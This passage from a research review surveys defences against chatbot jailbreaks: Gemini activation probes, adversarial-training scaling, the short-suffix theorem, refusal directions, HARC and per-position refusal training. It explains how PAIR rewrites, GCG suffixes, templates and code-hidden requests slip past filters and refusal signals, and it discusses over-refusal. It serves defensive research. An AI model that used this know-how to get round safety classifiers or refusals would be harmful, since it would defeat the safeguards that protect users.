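A full language model that checks every prompt can cost as much to run as the model it protects. A *probe* is a much smaller classifier that takes as input the protected model's internal activations, which that model computes anyway. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) develops probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and Google has used its findings to deploy such probes in Gemini.

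The simplest probe gives every token a score and takes the average:

score = (1/n) × Σⱼ w·xⱼ,

where n is the number of tokens, xⱼ is the activation at token j and w is a learned set of weights. The system flags the prompt if the score passes a threshold. A short harmful passage in a very long prompt barely changes the average, and this probe missed 99% of the attacks hidden in long prompts. The researchers' preferred probe calculates weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest. It missed 3%.

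The table compares several classifiers on shorter prompts. The "stored jailbreaks" are harmful requests that the researchers modified with published methods. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced the "narrative rewrites" by working each harmful request into a story or similar scenario. An automatic judge then checked that the reply was still harmful.

| Classifier | Plain attacks missed | Stored jailbreaks missed | Narrative rewrites missed | Harmless security prompts flagged |
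|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average probe | 13.7% | 70.5% | 47.6% | 11.4% |
| Preferred probe | 8.6% | 2.4% | 42.5% | 6.7% |
| Probe designed by an AI search | 9.7% | 11.3% | 27.6% | 5.4% |
| Most sensitive probe | 8.4% | 0.8% | 3.9% | 17.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with instructions | 8.6% | 8.7% | 20.7% | 14.1% |

The preferred probe caught nearly all the stored jailbreaks but missed over 40% of the narrative rewrites. Catching published jailbreaks is therefore weak evidence that a classifier will catch fluent rewrites like those PAIR produces. The most sensitive probe caught almost all of both, but it flagged 44% of harmless long prompts, which would make it unusable.

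Kramár and colleagues first generated the rewrites with an iterative method modelled on PAIR, but dropped it because it worked no better than asking for a single rewrite. This fits the earlier evidence that much of the success of iterative attacks comes from repeated attempts, although feedback might help more with a different attacker model or a better-defended target.

The probes' training data contained neither kind of jailbreak, so the results measure how well the probes generalise from ordinary attacks, not how many rewrites they would need to learn from. A natural next experiment would be to train the same probe on 1, 10 and 100 of the narrative rewrites.

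Combining a probe with a language model gave a lower overall error rate than using either alone, though the margins of error were wide. The probe decided the clear cases and passed the uncertain ones, about 8% of prompts, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This cost about a fiftieth as much as sending every prompt to Flash.

Kramár and colleagues say their methods do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, which are designed around the defence they target. Published filters have a poor record against such attacks, and filters were among the defences that Nasr and colleagues defeated. They also ran a competition with more than 500 human attackers, who succeeded in every scenario, including ones where the stored attacks had failed completely.

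## What scaling studies, theory and model internals say about generalisation

Few of the studies described so far varied the number of training examples, and none did so across a wide range of model sizes. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) did both, but mostly with text classifiers instead of chatbots. Larger models needed fewer adversarial examples but more computation than smaller ones to reach the same attack success rate.

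### Model size

Howe and colleagues built their classifiers from Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion. The table gives the six tasks and the worst-case accuracy of the smallest and largest Pythia models before any attack.

| Task | What the classifier decides | 7.6 million | 11.6 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | Whether an email is spam | 98% | 99% |
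| IMDB | Whether a film review is positive | 86% | 96% |
| Helpful | Which of two conversations has the more helpful assistant | 61% | 61% |
| Harmless | Which of two conversations has the more harmless assistant | 59% | 69% |
| PasswordMatch | Whether two passwords are the same | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| WordLength | Which of two words is longer | 88% | 96% |

An attack succeeded if it turned a correct answer into a wrong one. The attacks were GCG, a faster suffix search called BEAST, and a baseline that tries random tokens.

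Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably harder to attack. On film reviews, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million.

In each round of adversarial training, Howe and colleagues attacked the current model, added 200 new attacked examples to a pool, and trained on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from ordinary data. On several tasks, five rounds, with a total of 1,000 new attacked examples, cut the ASR from above 90% to below 20%. Further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size.

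Larger models needed fewer rounds, but this is weaker evidence of faster learning than it seems. Where they started with an advantage, they kept it but did not increase it, so part of their apparent efficiency came from starting ahead. The attacks also increased from 8 to 64 GCG steps over the course of training, which lasted 5 rounds for the largest Pythia model and 60 for the smallest. In the fifth round, the largest model therefore trained on 64-step attacks and the smallest on attacks of about 13 steps. If stronger attacks make better training examples, this would also favour the larger models.

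Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND operations, so a model ten times larger must need only a tenth as many examples to match the smaller model's training computation. The reduction in examples was smaller than that. For a developer with thirty observed jailbreaks, examples are scarcer than computing time, so the larger model would still be the better choice. Gemma-3-27B, the largest model in the *AttentionSwitch* study, also best tolerated full fine-tuning on 30 examples, but one model is little evidence of a trend.

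### Attack and defence budgets

Howe and colleagues also measured how much an attacker gains by spending more. They fitted straight lines to the logarithm of the odds of success, which corresponds to

ρ/(1 − ρ) = 10ᵇ × κᵃ,

where ρ is the success rate, κ is the attacker's computation, and a and b are fitted numbers. If a were 1, ten times the computation would raise a success rate of 2% to about 17%. Success rose smoothly with computation both before and after adversarial training, so a low ASR at one budget does not mean the attack has stopped working.

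They then asked how much computation an attacker needs to keep a 2% success rate as the defender trains for longer. When the attacker's computation is plotted against the defender's on logarithmic scales, a slope of 1 means that the attacker must double their computation each time the defender does, while a slope of 0.5 means that the attacker needs only 1.4 times as much. On the spam task, the slope was below 1 for every size of Pythia model. The slopes were worse for the defender when the attack differed from the one used in training.

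At a given level of training, larger models took more compute to attack, relative to the compute used to train them. Howe and colleagues suggest that if this trend continues, defence could eventually require less compute than attack. They are extrapolating from one type of defence, however, and an attacker who can write a fluent new scenario may not need more compute.

### How far classifiers resemble chatbots

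Clean accuracy usually stayed the same or improved during adversarial training, so these classifiers didn't become robust by always giving the same answer. This makes the results easier to interpret than those of most refusal studies, where a low ASR can hide severe over-refusal. The attacks also left the correct answer unchanged, whereas PAIR can rewrite a harmful request until answering it is harmless.

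The evidence is most relevant to the input classifiers that some developers place in front of a chatbot. It is less relevant to refusals in conversation, because the attacks all inserted a short string of tokens and none rewrote the text. Even moving the string, a much smaller change than a PAIR rewrite makes, could make the training less effective. After training against strings at the end of the prompt, large models resisted most attacks with a string placed 90% of the way through, while some small models improved much less. No model reliably resisted a string at the beginning, though Howe and colleagues ran that test only once per model.

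The only test on chatbots used GCG against Qwen2.5 models that already had safety training. The attack success rate fell steadily as model size increased. Howe and colleagues attribute this to larger models learning more from the safety training, but they did not control that training, so its content could also have differed between sizes.

### Distance from the training examples

In a seminar talk at Sorbonne Université, *On distance-dependent jailbreak refusal training*, Wang (2026) proposed studying generalisation in chatbots more directly, by training a model on a few jailbreaks and measuring how its refusals of other jailbreaks depend on their distance from the training examples.

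Wang selects 47 training prompts with many close neighbours from WildJailbreak, a public collection of more than 80,000 examples, and 2,999 test prompts at varied distances. Wang measures distance using the model's own embeddings, after reducing their number of dimensions. Wang fine-tunes Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B with LoRA, and a larger model judges the replies. No paper with the results appears to be public as of December 2026.

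The design could produce a curve of refusal against distance for a small, fixed training set, which the field lacks. How to read that curve would depend on what the distance measures. Two prompts may be close because they ask for the same harmful thing or because they use the same fictional framing, and a developer would want refusals to generalise across prompts that share the harmful request, but not across those that share only the framing. Testing harmless prompts at the same distances would help to distinguish the two. The test is also static, so it can't show how quickly a live attacker would find a prompt far enough away to avoid refusal.

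*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* took harmless phrases from harmful training prompts, such as ordinary requests for help, and reworded them to be less and less like the originals. The trained models refused the reworded phrases less often as the similarity fell. They were also more likely to refuse harmless test questions whose internal representations were close to those of the phrases. If refusals of harmful rewrites fade in the same way, training on a few PAIR prompts would leave distant rewrites unprotected while making the model refuse harmless text near the training examples.

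### The short-suffix theorem

In *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) studied a different kind of generalisation. They proved a result about how long the adversarial suffixes in training need to be to protect against longer ones.

The theorem is about a simplified model that learns linear regression from its prompt, using a single attention layer without the usual non-linear step. The prompt contains N solved examples, each a list x of d numbers with the answer y = w·x, and one unsolved example. To make the model's prediction for the unsolved example as wrong as possible, the attacker appends M more solved examples and may shift the x in each by a distance of up to ε.

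The proof assumes that training starts from a particular kind of initial weights, runs indefinitely, and minimises an upper bound on the error under attack. To get a simple formula, Fu, Ding and colleagues also assume that M grows no faster than N and that ε grows in proportion to √d. The error under attack is then at most of the order of

d + d²/N + N² × M_test²/M_train⁴,

where M_train and M_test are the suffix lengths in training and testing. The last term equals N² × (√M_test/M_train)⁴, so it stays the same if M_train grows with the square root of M_test. A defender who wants to keep the same bound when attackers move from 30-token to 120-token suffixes needs to double the length used in training, not quadruple it. The formula omits constant factors and gives only an upper limit, so it can't tell a developer which length is enough.

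The theorem also does not show how many training examples a model needs, because it treats training as minimising the average error over all possible regression tasks, as if data were unlimited. Shorter suffixes save computation. In experiments on five chatbots, training against 20-token GCG suffixes took about 12 to 14 hours, compared with 18 to 20 hours for 50-token suffixes.

Those experiments support the square-root relationship for GCG, where the correlation between ASR and √M_test/M_train was above 0.7 on every model. For other suffix attacks, the correlation was often weak or absent, in some cases because training had already reduced their success to almost zero.

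Fu, Ding and colleagues also tested PAIR and DeepInception, neither of which uses suffixes. The table shows ASRs on 100 requests.

| Suffix length in training | PAIR, Vicuna-7B | PAIR, Qwen2.5-7B | DeepInception, Vicuna-7B | DeepInception, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 84% | 71% | 76% | 89% |
| 5 tokens | 53% | 20% | 39% | 0% |
| 10 tokens | 48% | 17% | 15% | 0% |
| 20 tokens | 42% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
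| 30 tokens | 50% | 19% | 0% | 0% |
| 40 tokens | 44% | 24% | 0% | 0% |
| 50 tokens | 55% | 26% | 0% | 0% |

Training on suffixes reduced PAIR's success considerably, but training on longer suffixes did not reduce it further. The differences between the trained models are small enough to be due to chance. The models probably became more resistant because they learned to refuse more often in general, but Fu, Ding and colleagues did not measure how often they refused harmless prompts that look harmful.

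The bound does not apply to free rewriting because it assumes that the attacker leaves the original prompt intact and adds M altered items after it. PAIR replaces the prompt, so there is no suffix whose length could serve as M_test. Counting every token of a rewrite as part of the attack would leave none of the N unaltered examples that the theorem assumes. Length is also a poor measure of how hard a rewrite is to recognise, since a short prompt with an unfamiliar framing may be harder to refuse than a long one in a style that appeared in training.

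### A single direction for refusal

In the *AttentionSwitch* study, training on just 30 examples, none of them jailbreaks, made models reject most stored PAIR prompts. Such a large effect from so little data would make sense if refusal depended on one internal signal that training could easily strengthen.

There is good evidence for such a signal, which is the kind of direction that fail-closed training removes. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) describes how Arditi and colleagues found it in 13 open chat models. They averaged each model's activations over harmful prompts and over harmless ones, and took the difference:

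r = μ_harmful − μ_harmless.

Adding this *refusal direction* to the activations made models refuse harmless prompts, while removing it stopped refusals with little effect on other abilities.

Yu, Do and colleagues (2025) go further and argue, in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, that adversarial attacks all work by removing this signal. If they are right, successful rewrites should produce weak refusal signals, and training on a small set of examples to protect the signal should work against every kind of rewrite.

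Amplifying a single internal feature can reduce PAIR's success without retraining the model. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) tested this on Phi-3 Mini and found that PAIR succeeded significantly less often, but only with strong amplification.

Other measurements fit the single mechanism less well. *JailbreakLens* (2024) reports that jailbreaks generally weaken the components that signal refusal and strengthen those that signal agreement, but to very different degrees. For GCG, the refusal signal did not fall, while the agreement signal rose from −0.02 to 0.98. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that when GCG suppresses the final refusal signal, an earlier pattern of refusal-related activity often remains, which a defence could use.

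Refusal also seems to involve more than one direction. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights february 25* (2025), a digest of research papers, describes a finding that sets of directions control refusal, with more dimensions in larger models. Training that strengthens only one direction may leave others for an attacker to exploit, which was the reason for fail-closed training.

### How PAIR prompts look inside the model

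*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured PAIR prompts along two separate directions, one for refusal and one for *harmfulness*, meaning whether the model represents the request as harmful. In Llama-3.1-8B, plain harmful requests activated both. Successful PAIR prompts activated the refusal direction but pushed the harmfulness direction below zero. Jailbreaks that give the model a persona did the opposite, and requests hidden in computer code suppressed both.

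This contradicts the idea that every jailbreak works by suppressing refusal, because the model complied while its refusal signal was active. Chua and colleagues suggest that the prompt had by then committed the model to complying, but they don't explain why the refusal signal didn't prevent this. The prompts may have drifted until they really were less harmful, but that is unlikely to explain everything, because both signals became strong again once the model started to answer, as they do in replies to plain harmful requests.

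Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, found a similar pattern with jailbreak templates. They trained a classifier on Llama-3.1-8B's attention patterns to recognise harmful prompts, then applied it to 100 harmful requests placed inside templates. The templates raised the rate of harmful replies from 5% to 27%. The classifier tended to give the 27 successful prompts lower harmfulness scores than the 73 that failed. A randomly chosen success scored higher than a randomly chosen failure only 22% of the time.

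A filter based on this score, set to block about 5% of harmless prompts, stopped 42.5% of the failed attacks but only 4 of the 27 successful ones. Similarly, a training set of harmful prompts that the model already refuses may contain few examples of the prompts it fails to recognise. Irpan and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping only jailbreaks that had worked on the model they were training.

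HARC, the training method that Chua and colleagues propose, ties the two directions together. For a harmful prompt, it adds the loss

max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_refuse),

where p_harm and p_refuse measure how closely the activations match each direction, and m is the level both should reach. For harmless prompts, the loss pushes both down. HARC applies the same idea to the first 32 tokens of the reply. The next table compares it with ordinary fine-tuning on the same data.

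| Model | Training | PAIR ASR | XSTest refused | CoCoNot refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 47.0% | 10.9% | 7.4% |
| | Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.7% | 23.9% | 27.5% |
| | HARC | 6.0% | 3.5% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 74.8% | 9.1% | 9.4% |
| | Ordinary fine-tuning | 15.7% | 33.9% | 40.9% |
| | HARC | 14.0% | 2.6% | 4.2% |

CoCoNot, like XSTest, is a test of over-refusal. HARC and ordinary fine-tuning worked about equally well against PAIR, but HARC's models refused far fewer harmless prompts. The comparison doesn't prove that linking the two directions caused this difference, because HARC also penalises changes to the model's predictions on harmless prompts and the ordinary fine-tuning did not. Chua and colleagues describe their jailbreaks as static, and they used a large public training set, so the results don't show how many examples either method needs.

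HARC did less well against requests hidden in code, lowering their success rate on Llama only from 35% to 29%. Chua and colleagues explain that their method amplifies a sign of harm that the model already detects, and these prompts produce almost no such sign. The same limit probably applies to any training on a few dozen examples, since learning to recognise a new disguise may take many more.

### The first words of the reply

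A different explanation is that safety training mainly changes how replies begin. Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*, tested Llama-3-8B with six kinds of attack. Of its 480 refusals, 478 contained a refusal word within the first five tokens, as did 441 of the 70B model's 443.

If refusing means choosing a different first word, a few examples could be enough to teach it. But the protection would be fragile, because a rewritten prompt that gets the model to start complying would usually get the rest of the answer too. If so, training a model to stop partway through a harmful answer should help against PAIR, especially since the harm may become obvious only in the reply.

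Yuan and colleagues tested this on the 70B base model, using 3,000 harmful requests and 60,000 ordinary examples. One version used refusals after harmful openings, the same kind of training that Coalson and Hong tested. In another, they added the loss

−Σₜ log p("sorry" | request, first t tokens of a harmful answer),

which trains the model to refuse at every position in the answer. A harmful answer of 200 tokens then provides 200 places to learn to stop, without requiring another harmful request.

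| Training | PAIR | Text-completion attack | Code attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 76% | 95% | 86% |
| Harmful openings | 78% | 25% | 88% |
| Refusal at every position | 36% | 5% | 28% |
| Both | 24% | 4% | 21.5% |

The text-completion attack removes the chat formatting so that the model continues a text instead of answering a user. Training on harmful openings worked well against this attack but made no difference to PAIR, whose success rates of 76% and 78% differ by one request out of 50. Training at every position halved PAIR's success rate. Weak protection after the first few words therefore seems to be part of the problem, but training on examples that each switch once from compliance to refusal is not enough to fix it.

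With both changes, average over-refusal on XSTest rose from 19% to 64%, so the model may also have become more likely to refuse everything. Adding 200 XSTest prompts to the training data lowered the rate to 18% on the remaining prompts, while the average ASR over all six attacks rose only from 9% to 13%. Yuan and colleagues report no separate PAIR result for that version. As in fail-closed training, the extra examples came from the same collection as the test, which makes the lower over-refusal rate less reliable.

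The wording of refusals may connect this explanation with the refusal direction. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, studied a one-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model and argues that repeated openings such as "I'm sorry" push its activations in similar directions during training. The *stable rank* measures how widely a set of changes is spread over different directions. For the first words of the training refusals, it equals

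1/(share of refusals that begin with the most common token).

The stable rank is 1 if every refusal begins with the same token and 10 if there are ten equally common openings. In small fine-tuning experiments, more varied openings were associated with changes spread over more directions, and removing a single direction then weakened refusals less.

Varied refusal openings are very easy to produce, so they are an attractive addition to a small training set. But Labunets tested attacks that edit the model's activations, which PAIR can't do, and no one has tested whether varied refusals help against rewritten prompts.

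### Features that differ between jailbreaks

Training on a few examples would also fail if each kind of jailbreak used different features of the prompt, because a model could learn to refuse one style of rewrite without learning anything useful about the next. After training on PAIR prompts, the *CHASE* control model resisted PAIR but hardly improved against TAP, which is largely consistent with this explanation.

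In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) looked for such differences inside five open models. They collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts by applying 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests. They then trained probes on the model's activations at the end of the prompt to predict whether each attempt would succeed.

Probes that had seen the attack method in training were right more than 80% of the time on three models and at least 70% on the other two. The researchers then left the ten most successful methods out of training, one at a time. Average accuracy on the missing method was usually below 70%, and many probes did worse than guessing. Probes transferred better on Ministral-8B, which Kirch and colleagues describe as having had no safety fine-tuning.

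When Kirch and colleagues used probes to alter the activations, they could nearly double the rate of harmful replies or reduce it by about as much as supervised safety training did. The features they identified with the probes therefore influenced the models' behaviour, even though they did not carry over reliably to other attacks.

Luo and colleagues got better transfer on Llama-3.1-8B with a probe trained to predict attack success instead of harmfulness. On a family of templates it had not seen, the probe ranked a successful attack above a failed one 87.5% of the time, compared with 93% for familiar families. On the more varied WildJailbreak prompts, the figure was 72.5%. These percentages measure ranking, so they can't be compared directly with the accuracies Kirch and colleagues reported.

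The templates were also more alike than the 35 attack methods. The five template families were applied to the same requests, and three of them had only two successes each. Luo and colleagues say that their result does not extend to different types of attack. The two studies are therefore compatible, since a probe may recognise a new template from a familiar type of attack and still miss an unfamiliar type. PAIR could produce either type, because its attacker often returns to role-play but can also invent other framings.

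Neither study tested a live PAIR attack, and a probe's failure to transfer does not prove that refusal training would fail too. A probe is trained on fixed activations, whereas refusal training can change the activations and may connect features that were previously separate. Researchers could test whether probes predict how refusal training generalises by training a model to refuse one style of rewrite and checking whether it improves most against the styles on which a probe trained on the same examples works best.
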